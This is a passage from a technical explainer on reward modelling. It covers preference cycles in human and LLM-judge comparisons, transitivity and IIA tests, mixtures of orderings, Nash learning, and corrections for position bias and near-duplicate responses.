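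|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% | 12% |
| 75% | 90% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% | Under 0.001% |

Repeated judgments help to tell accidental cycles from real ones, because accidental cycles become rarer as votes accumulate, while cycles in the underlying preferences become clearer. The exception is when three responses are equally good, in which case accidental cycles occur 25% of the time however many votes there are.

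Establishing that a particular cycle exists takes a lot of data, because each of its three majorities has to be distinguishable from an even split. If the true win rates are all 70%, about 60 votes per pair give an 80% chance that all three pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Picking the most striking triple and testing it on the same votes is invalid, because 50 responses contain 19,600 triples and some will look cyclic by chance.

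### Three conditions on the win rates

With enough votes to estimate win rates, a developer can test weak and strong stochastic transitivity directly. A third condition asks whether the win rates could come from a mixture of consistent rankings, held either by different annotators or by one annotator at different times. For every triple, and in every order of its members, this requires

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

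Any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. If 70% of rankings put A above B and 70% put B above C, at least 40% do both, so at least 40% must put A above C. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) note in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that, for up to five options, a mixture of rankings requires only inequalities of this kind.

The table applies the three conditions to four sets of win rates.

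| A over B, B over C, A over C | Weak | Strong | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 80%, 65% | Holds | Fails by 15 points | Holds (0.85) |
| 90%, 90%, 60% | Holds | Fails by 30 points | Fails (1.20) |
| 67%, 67%, 33% (a cycle) | Fails | Fails by 33 points | Just holds (1.00) |
| 70%, 70%, 30% (a cycle) | Fails | Fails by 40 points | Fails (1.10) |

The last two rows look similar but have different explanations. Annotators who are individually consistent but disagree with each other can produce a cycle of three responses in which each beats the next up to two thirds of the time. They can't produce one at 70%, so a cycle that strong means that individual judgments are inconsistent.

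Ranked data always pass the mixture test, because the win rates implied by a set of rankings are averages over those rankings. Collecting more rankings can reveal cycles in the majority vote, but it cannot make the data fail the test.

### Evidence from human choices

In the classic experiment, Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), participants repeatedly chose between two gambles from a set of five. The first gamble offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, the second an 8/24 chance of $4.75, and so on to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The difference in odds between neighbouring gambles is hard to notice, so some people took the larger prize. The difference in odds between the first and last gambles is obvious, and the same people took the better chance. Their choices formed a cycle in the direction Tversky had predicted. However, he had selected participants who had shown signs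 of this pattern in a preliminary session, so the experiment shows that such cycles exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and results from more than 20 other studies of intransitive choice. They argued that many of these results are consistent with a person whose preferences are transitive at every moment but vary over time. This is the mixture condition applied to one person.

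Neither result translates directly into a cycle rate for people who judge chatbot answers. The gambles were designed to produce cycles and differ in only two ways, while answers differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else. Jahan and colleagues measured cycles only for LLM judges. A useful human study would have the same people judge every pair among several answers to one prompt, more than once. Common preference datasets don't include judgments collected this way.

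### Cycle rates of LLM judges

LLM judges are cheap to test, and two studies report how often their verdicts on written answers form cycles.

| Judge | Material | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Long-form answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 Scout | Long-form answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Long-form answers | 15.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9–22.9% |

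The first three figures come from Jahan and colleagues, who prompted each judge three times per comparison, at the least random output setting, and took the majority verdict. This removes most random variation but not a consistent bias towards one position. Swapping the two answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama by about two percentage points and barely affected GPT-4o, so the judges with more cycles were also more sensitive to answer order.

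Jahan and colleagues do not report how many triples they tested. They call a triple "not testable" when one answer wins both of its comparisons, although such a triple is transitive. If they excluded these triples from the total, random choices would produce cycles in more than 25% of the rest, and the judges would be further from chance than the percentages indicate.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports the AlpacaEval figures, which average each judge's preference over both orders of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when all three chatbots were of similar ability, and the fewest when at least one was clearly weaker than the others. GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate was about 21–23% whatever the chatbots' ability, close to what coin flips would give. For more than 96% of prompts, swapping the order of the answers reversed at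 least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts.

GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on prompts where all three of its verdicts stayed the same after the answers were swapped, so order does not explain every cycle. Xu and colleagues suggest that when answers are similar in quality, the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs, as Tversky's participants did with odds and prizes. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased the number of cycles, and allowing ties increased both. A checklist of evaluation criteria helped slightly.

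Both of these judges are now old, so the pattern in their results is more informative than the exact figures. Averaging over the two orders of presentation reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17–44% compared with assigning the order at random. Developers can therefore remove a sizeable share of an LLM judge's cycles by doubling the number of calls, provided the judge is good enough to have a preference once the effect of position cancels out.

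Song and colleagues used a stricter statistical test on a simpler task. They gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models the Tversky gambles and two similar sets. Each model made 20 choices per pair, in both orders and with ten random seeds. They repeated the experiment in six formats that differed only in how they displayed odds and prizes. For every combination of model, gamble set and format, they computed Bayes factors for both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture of rankings. Each Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the transitive model divided by their probability under a model that allows any win rates.

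Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity, meaning the data were at least 3.16 times as probable under the unrestricted model. Ten of the 11 counted against the mixture model and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from models tuned for chat or following instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the odds were shown as percentages and the prizes with dollar signs.

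A model can pass this test without having sensible preferences. If it always picked the gamble listed first, each gamble would win half of its comparisons once the two orders were pooled, and win rates of 50% throughout fit a mixture of rankings very well. This may be part of the reason the untuned models' results consistently favoured the mixture.

### One noisy ordering or several

A judge whose verdicts form cycles might have one underlying ordering and make random errors, or it might draw on several conflicting orderings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to distinguish these explanations for seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair among 50 items. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city,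 and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. The models saw each pair in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions, with random letters as labels.

Their test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. It sorts the items by Borda count, takes each triple i, j, k in that order, and averages the shortfall:

D = average of max{ max[P(i over j), P(j over k)] − P(i over k), 0 }

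Some shortfall will occur by chance, so Chawla and colleagues estimated how much. They fitted a non-decreasing curve that predicts each win rate from the gap between two Borda counts. They then simulated the votes 1,000 times from that curve and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one. The real shortfall was significantly larger for every combination of model and task tested, even when they kept the wording and order fixed. In one triple, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

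Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the choices. This does not rule out a single ordering altogether, because strong stochastic transitivity also fails when some items are noisier than others or when some pairs are easier to compare, as with the rectangles of similar shape. The simulation also uses gaps in Borda counts to approximate gaps in scores, which works best when the scores are close together.

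With so many votes, even a tiny departure can be statistically significant, so the size of the excess matters more. For OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, the average shortfall exceeded the simulated one by about 9 percentage points. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was 0.02 percentage points, which would make no practical difference when fitting scores.

To model the inconsistency, Chawla and colleagues combined several Bradley-Terry orderings:

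P(i over j) = Σ (over orderings k) π(k) × { α(k)/2 + [1 − α(k)] × σ[s(i, k) − s(j, k)] }

For each comparison, the model first draws an ordering k with probability π(k). It then picks the winner by coin flip with probability α(k), and otherwise according to the scores s in that ordering. Suppose there are no coin flips and three equally likely orderings, in which A, B and C have weights of 9, 3 and 1 in the first, 1, 9 and 3 in the second, and 3, 1 and 9 in the third. A beats B 75%, 10% and 75% of the time in the three orderings, or 53% overall. By symmetry, B beats C and C beats A at the same rate, so combining three transitive orderings produces a weak cycle.

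Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five orderings and tested the fit on held-out pairs. In most cases it predicted the win rates of these pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on half-lives and car dilemmas. The additional orderings improved predictions little or not at all on jokes and city populations, even though the fit assigned more than one ordering to five of the seven models on jokes and to at least four on populations.

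The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit had only one ordering, although the transitivity test had rejected a single ordering. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives is a clear example, with an excess shortfall of nearly 8 points. Something other than a mixture, such as unequal or correlated noise, must be responsible there.

There are also technical reasons for caution. Four of the fits converged poorly. In simulations, the method reliably recovered up to four orderings but did worse with five, and two models came close to using all five on one task. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models.

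A separate ordering also doesn't have to represent a separate set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in another. This inconsistency is about a fact, so a developer would want to correct it. The human votes on the car dilemmas are easier to interpret, since they came from many people. The fit attributed 59% of the votes to an ordering that protects children and pregnant women, 26% to one that protects doctors and executives, and 15% to a third.

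### Cycles from consistent annotators

A group can produce a cycle even if every member is consistent, as with the earlier rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. For the sea salt answers, these rankings could come from three annotators who value plain language, technical detail and cheerfulness respectively. Such a cycle is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century philosopher who analysed it in elections.

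With three annotators and three responses, a cycle requires exactly this combination of rankings or its mirror image. If each annotator picks one of the six rankings at random, the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%. If the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model with weights of 9, 3 and 1, the probability falls to 0.8%, because few annotators put C first.

More responses create more opportunities. Nine responses contain 84 triples, so three annotators who rank at random will produce 4.7 cyclic triples on average. Liu and colleagues prove that with n responses and at least three annotators, the chance of at least one cycle is at least

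1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance therefore approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The result holds for random rankings and also for rankings in which some responses are more popular than others, as long as the popularity weights stay within fixed limits. In the second case the constants depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

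The effect of adding annotators depends on how the rankings are generated. When rankings are random, the chance of a cycle among three responses rises only from 5.6% with three annotators to about 8.8% in a very large group. When the responses have weights of 9, 3 and 1, the chance falls towards zero, because the majority becomes more likely to prefer the response with the higher true win rate in each pair (75%, 75% and 90%).

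The assumptions of Liu and colleagues' theorem support a weaker conclusion than their claim that reward models are fundamentally unable to capture human preferences. Their model of unequal popularity uses the Plackett-Luce formula, under which win rates in the wider population obey Bradley-Terry exactly. One score per response would describe that population perfectly, and the cycles arise because a small panel is an imperfect sample of it. The cycles are real if the panel's own votes matter, as in a committee, but many are sampling error if the panel represents millions of users. Lasting cycles in a large population require groups with opposed tastes, like the three annotators above.

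### Removing cycles from the data

One remedy for cycles is to delete the judgments that cause them before training. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for data used to train LLM judges. Fourteen chatbots answered each question, and a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared every pair of answers in both orders. For each question, the method finds groups of answers in which a chain of wins or ties leads from any member to any other. It orders the answers in each group by number of wins, counting a tie as a win for both, and drops the judgments that disagree with that order. About 80% of the data remained.

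Yu and colleagues then trained a smaller judge on either the full data or the filtered data. Filtering made the judge more consistent, reducing the share of answers in inconsistent groups from 64.3% to 50.5%. Deleting a random 20% of the data had no comparable effect. The judge's agreement with human majorities rose much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%.

These percentages are not comparable with the cycle rates above, because one reversed verdict can place a whole list in an inconsistent group. If seven answers have a perfect order except that the last beats the first, all seven belong to one inconsistent group, a rate of 100%, although only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic. Verdicts that change with the order in which the answers are presented count as ties, which also enlarges the groups. The 68% that Yu and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Max therefore does not mean that two thirds of its triples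 are cyclic.

Filtering out the cycles does little harm if carelessness or position bias caused them. But if annotators wanted different things, filtering deletes the votes of whichever group disagrees with the overall win counts, and the cleaned dataset no longer shows that they disagreed.

### Models that can represent a cycle

Another option is to drop the assumption that each response has one score. The most direct way is to train a model that reads two responses together and predicts which one wins. Such a model can represent any pattern of preferences, but the number of calls needed to compare all pairs among K responses grows with K², and the prediction can change when the two responses are swapped.

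Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with what they call a general preference model. It reads each response once and gives it a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, response i gets two numbers, x(i) and y(i), and the log-odds that i beats j are

x(i)·y(j) − y(i)·x(j)

Swapping i and j reverses the sign, so the order of presentation has no effect. If y is 1 for every response, the formula becomes x(i) − x(j), which is the Bradley-Terry model. If three responses instead have pairs of numbers that are points spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, each response beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or about 70% of the time. Longer lists of numbers can represent any set of pairwise log-odds.

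On a test set of cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues found that their model was nearly always right, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. The Bradley-Terry result follows from the model's mathematics and is not evidence of how often cycles occur. Their model also beat the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, a general test of reward models that is more relevant to ordinary use.

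A preference model that can represent cycles can also learn accidental ones, which can't be distinguished from real cycles with only one vote per pair. Such a model also doesn't give each response a single score to maximize, so the developer needs a different rule for deciding what the language model should write.

### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which a team at Google DeepMind introduced, supplies such a rule. It treats training as a game between two policies, π and π′, each of which tries to write responses that beat the other's:

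max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In practice the objective also includes penalties that keep both policies close to the reference model.

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, a policy that always answers A loses 70% of its comparisons with one that always answers C. A policy that gives the three answers equally often wins half its comparisons against any opponent, so it is the equilibrium. Bradley-Terry scores depend on how often annotators compared each pair, but the equilibrium does not, provided the win rates are accurate.

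Whether users benefit from this variety depends on the prompt. They may welcome it when they ask for a poem, but if they asked why the sea is salty, a third of them would get the false answer that the salt comes from fish.

Nash learning doesn't guarantee variety either. Liu and colleagues prove that, without the penalties or exact ties, the equilibrium is a single response whenever one response beats every other by a majority. In one of their examples, the policy gives only one response, which beats its three rivals with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. Training with a reward model can collapse onto a narrow majority's choice in the same way. They also show that, when the panel is small, such a winner becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, the probability of having one falls roughly as 1/√n. But this result uses the same ranking model as their theorem on cycles,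 so it too partly reflects the small panel.

### The case for keeping a single score

A single score can be useful even when the judgments contain cycles, because fitting it averages over many comparisons. If one mistaken judgment ranks C above A, other comparisons involving A, C or similar responses move the scores back towards the right order. By this reasoning, a score's inability to represent cycles is an advantage when most cycles are mistakes.

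The AlpacaEval results give some support to this argument. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments on individual prompts formed cycles, but Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the 20 chatbots' overall win rates, averaged over prompts and both presentation orders. Smaller inconsistencies remained in these averages. For example, GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, so the two models should have beaten Claude 3 Opus equally often, but GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%.

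Discrepancies this large were enough to change a ranking based on one opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked the chatbots by win rate against a single baseline, using each of the 20 in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores gave a ranking closer to that of human voters on Chatbot Arena, raising the rank correlation from 95.0% to 96.4% with length control. Fitting one score per chatbot therefore improved on the usual single-baseline method even though the judge was not transitive.

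That experiment averaged over a set of prompts, but a reward model has to score responses to a single prompt, often from one vote per pair. It therefore has to average out errors across similar responses elsewhere in the data, which works if the errors are unrelated but not if they share a cause, such as position bias. Averaging also fails when more votes would not resolve the conflict. On the car dilemmas, more data would make the estimate of a single score more precise, but that score would still be a compromise between people who would save the child and people who would save the doctor.

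## Testing whether a choice depends on the rest of the list

Any loss that applies a softmax to three or more responses assumes IIA, meaning that the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on what else is in the list. Transitivity tests can't check this, because they use only pairs.

In the best-known counterexample, half of commuters drive to work and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Luce's formula keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1:1. Because the two buses are equally attractive, it predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. In reality, hardly anyone would stop driving because of the new colour, so about half would still drive and about a quarter would take each bus. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and the bus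 version is usually associated with Daniel McFadden, who applied the softmax to travel demand.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a version with text. The task is to guess a person's favourite pet, and the three responses are "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people divide evenly between dogs and cats, adding "feline" to the list should not take any votes from "dog", but the softmax cuts the share for "dog" from a half to a third. Lists of chatbot answers often contain such near-duplicates, because one language model may write every response in the list.

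### Luce's condition and Arrow's

The economist Kenneth Arrow used the same name, independence of irrelevant alternatives, for a condition on how voting rules combine people's preferences. It requires that whether a group ranks A above B depend only on how each member ranks A against B. Luce's condition is instead about how people choose.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. If the only options are red and blue, blue wins three votes to two. With green included, red has 7 pairwise wins, blue has 6 and green has 2, so the Borda count puts red first. A Bradley-Terry model trained on equal numbers of each comparison also puts red first. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, so the rule violates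 Arrow's condition.

Luce's condition still holds for red and blue in this example, because the odds of choosing blue over red are 3:2 with or without green. In the bus example, Luce's condition fails and Arrow's holds, because adding the blue bus changes the odds of choosing the car over the red bus but would not change the result of a vote between those two. A developer can find violations of Arrow's condition by calculation, from the training rule and a set of preferences, but testing Luce's condition requires people to choose from different lists.

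### The same opinions in three formats

Suppose A1 and A2 are two wordings of the plain answer about sea salt, and B is the technical answer. Sixty percent of annotators want a plain answer and don't care which wording they get. The other 40% want the technical one.

If annotators pick the best of the three, A1 and A2 each get 30% of the votes and B gets 40%. The softmax can match these shares exactly by giving A1 and A2 each a weight of 0.75 relative to B (0.3/0.4). Xu and colleagues use the same figures to show how a reward model learns to prefer the minority's answer.

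If annotators compare every pair separately, they prefer each plain answer to B 60% of the time and split evenly between the two plain answers. A Bradley-Terry model fits all three results if each plain answer has a weight of 1.5 (0.6/0.4) and B has a weight of 1.

If annotators rank all three responses, the orders A1, A2, B and A2, A1, B each account for 30% of the rankings, while B, A1, A2 and B, A2, A1 each account for 20%. Let w be the weight of each plain answer and 1 the weight of B. Plackett-Luce gives each of the first two orders the probability

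w/(2w + 1) × w/(w + 1)

and each of the last two the probability

1/(2w + 1) × 1/2

The likelihood is highest where the slope of its logarithm is zero:

1.2/w − 2/(2w + 1) − 0.6/(w + 1) = 0

This simplifies to 0.8w² − w − 1.2 = 0, which gives w = 2. The first choices alone would give w = 0.75, but the second choices raise the weight. When a plain answer comes first, the other plain answer always beats B, because the annotator wants a plain answer. Plackett-Luce treats the second choice as a fresh draw that B should sometimes win, so it attributes these consistent wins to higher quality.

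We vary the share of annotators who want a plain answer, and the last column of the table shows the shares at which each method ranks the two kinds of answer in the wrong order.

| Data and loss | Weight of a plain answer relative to B | Predicted wins of a plain answer over B | Wrong order when the share who want a plain answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-best choices, softmax | 0.75 | 43% | 50–67% |
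| All pairs, Bradley-Terry | 1.5 | 60% | Never |
| Full rankings, Plackett-Luce | 2 | 67% | 44–50% |

Duplicates therefore lower a response's estimated strength under single-best choices and raise it under full rankings. When a list may contain near-copies, it is safer to collect a full ranking and split it into all its pairs. Plackett-Luce is only a few percent more precise on short lists, even when its assumptions hold, and here it overstates the odds by a third.

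Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting choices from lists into pairs might help, but it does not if the annotator names only the best response. A1 then beats B in 30% of lists and loses to it in 40%, so the pairs give the same weight of 0.75. The annotators who chose A2 did not report how they would compare A1 with B.

### When the starting model already suits the majority

In real data, the number of near-duplicates varies from list to list. Xu and colleagues analyse a case with two kinds of response, in which each person likes one kind and is indifferent between responses of the same kind. Let p be the share of people who like the majority kind, ζ the share of the base model's responses that are of that kind, and K the length of the list. They prove that training on single-best choices favours the minority kind if K is at least three and p is below

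F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^K) / [1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K]

F is the average share of majority-kind responses in lists that contain both kinds. If all scores were equal, the softmax would predict that people choose the majority kind from these lists at rate F. If they choose it less often, training lowers its score.

For a base model that writes the majority kind 80% of the time, the thresholds are as follows.

| List length | Threshold F(0.8) | Result when 60% of people like the majority kind |
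|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | The majority kind scores higher |
| 3 | 0.60 | The two kinds score the same |
| 4 | 0.66 | The minority kind scores higher |
| 9 | 0.77 | The minority kind scores higher |

A base model that already suits most people therefore makes the problem worse, because it fills the lists with similar responses that split the majority's votes. If the model wrote both kinds of response equally often, the threshold would be 0.50 at every list length.

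According to the theorem, as the data grow, the trained model writes only the minority kind. This result depends on an objective in which the reward term grows with the number of examples and the KL penalty does not. The effect is smaller if the penalty's weight relative to the reward is fixed. In lists of four, the fitted weight of a majority-kind response is about 0.74. The trained model would then write the majority kind 17% of the time with β at 0.1 and 75% of the time with β at 1, down from 80%.

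Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment with two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually answered briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose a response written by GPT-4 about 70% of the time, whether the list held one response from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

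They then trained a small PaLM 2 reward model on 800 choices of each type and tested it on new pairs. Its accuracy was about 70% after training on pairs and below 50% after training on lists of four. This reversal is expected, because three GPT-4 responses that split 70% of the votes get about 23% each, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 response. The experiment shows that a neural network can make the same mistake as the formula, but the lists were unbalanced by design, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary datasets. There appears to be no direct replication with human annotators or a more recent reward model.

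Even when trained on pairs, a model can end up favouring the less popular idea. This can happen with methods that score a response by the logarithm of the language model's own probability, without dividing by a reference model's probability. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea to another, and there are 10 ways to phrase the first idea and 100 ways to phrase the second. Training on pairs makes each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the second. The total probabilities are then in the ratio 15 to 100, so the model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one.

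### How to run the test

The basic test is to put the same two responses in different lists and compare the odds of choosing one over the other. One group of annotators might choose between A1 and B, and another from A1, A2 and B. Luce's condition requires the odds of A1 over B to be the same in both groups. In the example above, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75.

About 160 annotators per list would give an 80% chance of detecting a change this large at the 5% significance level, but detecting a 10% change in the odds would take more than 8,000 per list. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, recount that Luce made a similar calculation and also concluded that a precise test would take thousands of choices.

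A general test, which looks for any violation in any list, is much harder. Seshadri and Ugander prove that, in the worst case, the number of choices required grows at least as fast as the square root of the combined length of all the lists tested. Twenty responses can form more than a million lists, with a combined length of over ten million, and each additional response roughly doubles that length. When all the lists are pairs, the test checks whether a Bradley-Terry model fits, and the lower bound grows only in proportion to the number of responses. These limits apply even to the best possible test, but the results don't provide such a test. In simulations that Seshadri and Ugander cite, several older tests from economics often rejected IIA when it was true, even in very large samples, and often failed to reject it when it was false.

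A developer should therefore decide in advance which violations matter and test only for those. The most useful addition to a list is a near-copy of one of the two responses, because two simple theories of choice predict different results. If we add a copy of B to a list of A and B, Luce's formula predicts that A loses votes and the odds of A over B stay the same. The other theory predicts that the copy takes votes only from B, so A keeps its share, and its odds over B double if the copy takes half of B's votes. Adding an unrelated response and a clearly worse one would test for other effects. As in a transitivity test, each response should appear in every position equally often.

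### Context effects in people and language models

Experiments have found that an added option can either hurt or help the option it resembles. In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its votes from similar ones, as with the buses. In the attraction effect, adding an inferior version of an option makes the original look better. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard test of the attraction effect, which Huber and colleagues introduced in 1982. The experimenters add a decoy that is worse in every respect than only one of the two original options, and see whether more people choose the option that beats it. In the compromise effect, an option gains votes when a new alternative makes it the middle choice.

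For chatbot answers, the decoy could be a copy of A with a factual error. If it leads annotators to rank A above B when they would otherwise prefer B, splitting the ranking into pairs won't remove the effect, because the recorded order of A and B has changed.

Seshadri and Ugander caution that most human experiments used only three options, and that the effects often conflict in direction and size. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how people choose from longer lists. We also can't infer from them how often annotators violate IIA when they rank chatbot answers.

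Language models show some of the same effects. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on choices between job candidates. Both models showed an attraction effect, although GPT-4 showed none in the first experiment on hiring a mechanical engineer. A wider range of inferior candidates could act as decoys for GPT-4.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) report the most careful recent test in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They made almost 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option in a list. The tasks were to identify what a customer wanted or the topic of a news story, so the results may not carry over to judging responses. For each text, they measured the odds of the correct label against the strongest wrong label, then added a third option to see whether those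 odds changed. They ran every list twice to estimate the model's random variation, and subtracted it from the squared change in log-odds.

Every kind of added option changed the odds. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically changed them by a factor of about 1.2. A paraphrase of the wrong label typically changed them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. Adding the paraphrase lowered the average probability of the correct label only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's formula predicts about 49%. The paraphrase took its probability almost entirely from the original wrong label, but it got only about a third of their combined share instead of half. A label that was similar to the wrong label, but not a paraphrase of it, also took probability from it. This is the similarity effect, the opposite of attraction.

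The distortion grew with the length of the list, reaching a typical factor of about 2.7 at 255 options. Rajput and colleagues could remove it by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option, but the model then chose the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. A standard reward model is designed to score each option independently of the rest of the list, so testing its scores can't show whether the annotators' choices depended on the list.

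### Position in the list

LLM judges are also sensitive to the order of the responses. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), two judges ranked lists of responses shown in random order. On humour, the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge ranked the response shown first as the worst in 39% of lists, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge did so in 67%. In a list of five, chance would give 20%. In another setting the Qwen figure was only 4%, so a correction for order estimated on one task may be wrong for another.

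Position bias also affects pairs, as the transitivity tests showed. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models, now a few generations old, and found that swapping the two responses reversed 55.4% of verdicts. Independent random errors can't explain a rate above 50%, because if a judge chooses A with probability p each time, two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

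*DIAL* (2026) handles position bias in pairs by adding a term b to the Bradley-Terry model for each judge. If response i appears first and j second, then

P(i over j) = σ[s(i) − s(j) + b]

A positive b means the judge favours the first response. After fitting the model, the developer drops b and uses only the scores. This works only if presentation order varies enough to separate b from the scores. If A always appears before B, and the data contain no other comparisons, a preference for A looks the same as a preference for the first position. A Plackett-Luce model could include a similar term for each position in a list.

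These terms correct for position but not for the influence of the other responses. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) notes that when a language model scores several candidates in one prompt, each score depends on both the candidate's position and the other candidates in the list. A score of 8 in one list may therefore not mean the same as an 8 in another. Some designs avoid order effects by limiting how much the model can use one candidate when it processes another.

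### Removing or reweighting duplicates

The simplest remedy for near-duplicates is to remove them before annotators see the list. If A1 and B are the only responses, the single-best choices give the correct weight of 1.5. Deleting A2 after the annotators have chosen does not work, because this discards its 30% of the votes and A1 still trails B, 30% to 40%. A developer who finds the duplicates late should add their votes together instead. Similar wording isn't enough to identify duplicates, because "the salt comes from rocks" and "the salt comes from fish" differ by only one word but make different claims.

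Duplicates can also distort a reward model trained on separate pairs if no Bradley-Terry model fits the data exactly. In the earlier 70% cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), equal sampling gives all three responses the same score. If we add an exact copy of C and compare every pair equally often, B beats both copies 70% of the time and A loses to both 70% of the time. The average win rates become 57% for B, 50% for C and its copy, and 43% for A. B now has the highest score, although nobody's opinion has changed. Adding the copy has the same effect as comparing A and B with C more often.

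Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, correct for this by giving more weight to unusual responses. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts are close together, and set each response's weight to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. They then multiply each pair's term in the loss by the weights of both responses. If C and its copy each have half of C's original weight, the three scores in the example are equal again.

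Procaccia and colleagues prove that, under this loss, adding a response that is close enough to an existing one barely changes the scores. They also tested the loss on one prompt, "Describe Paris", using GPT-4o mini to write the responses and simulate annotators with different preferences for food, art and romance. With the standard loss, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted loss, the rewards stayed about the same.

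The proof assumes the data include enough comparisons of every pair to estimate each win rate, but a newly generated response often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses to get around this. They also stress that their example does not show how common harmful duplicates are in practice.

### Choice models without IIA

Another approach is to keep the duplicates and change the model of choice. *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (2026) explains one option, the nested logit, as a choice in two stages, first of a group and then of an item within it. A group's total weight is

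[Σ (over items i in the group) w(i)^(1/λ)]^λ

where λ is between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, the weights simply add up and the model is the ordinary softmax. As λ approaches 0, a group of identical items counts as a single option. In the example of sea salt, A1 and A2 form one group, with a total weight of 2^λ × w. It must equal 1.5 to match the 60% of votes for a plain answer.

| λ | Fitted weight of each plain answer relative to B |
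|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 |
| Close to 0 | 1.5 |

All three rows fit the single-best choices equally well. To estimate λ, the developer needs choices from lists with different numbers of duplicates. Someone also has to decide which responses belong in the same group.

A correlated model avoids fixed groups by letting the noise on similar responses be correlated. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study the version with normally distributed noise, which extends Thurstone's general formula to lists. They prove that pairwise comparisons alone can't determine the correlations, but choices of the best of three responses can.

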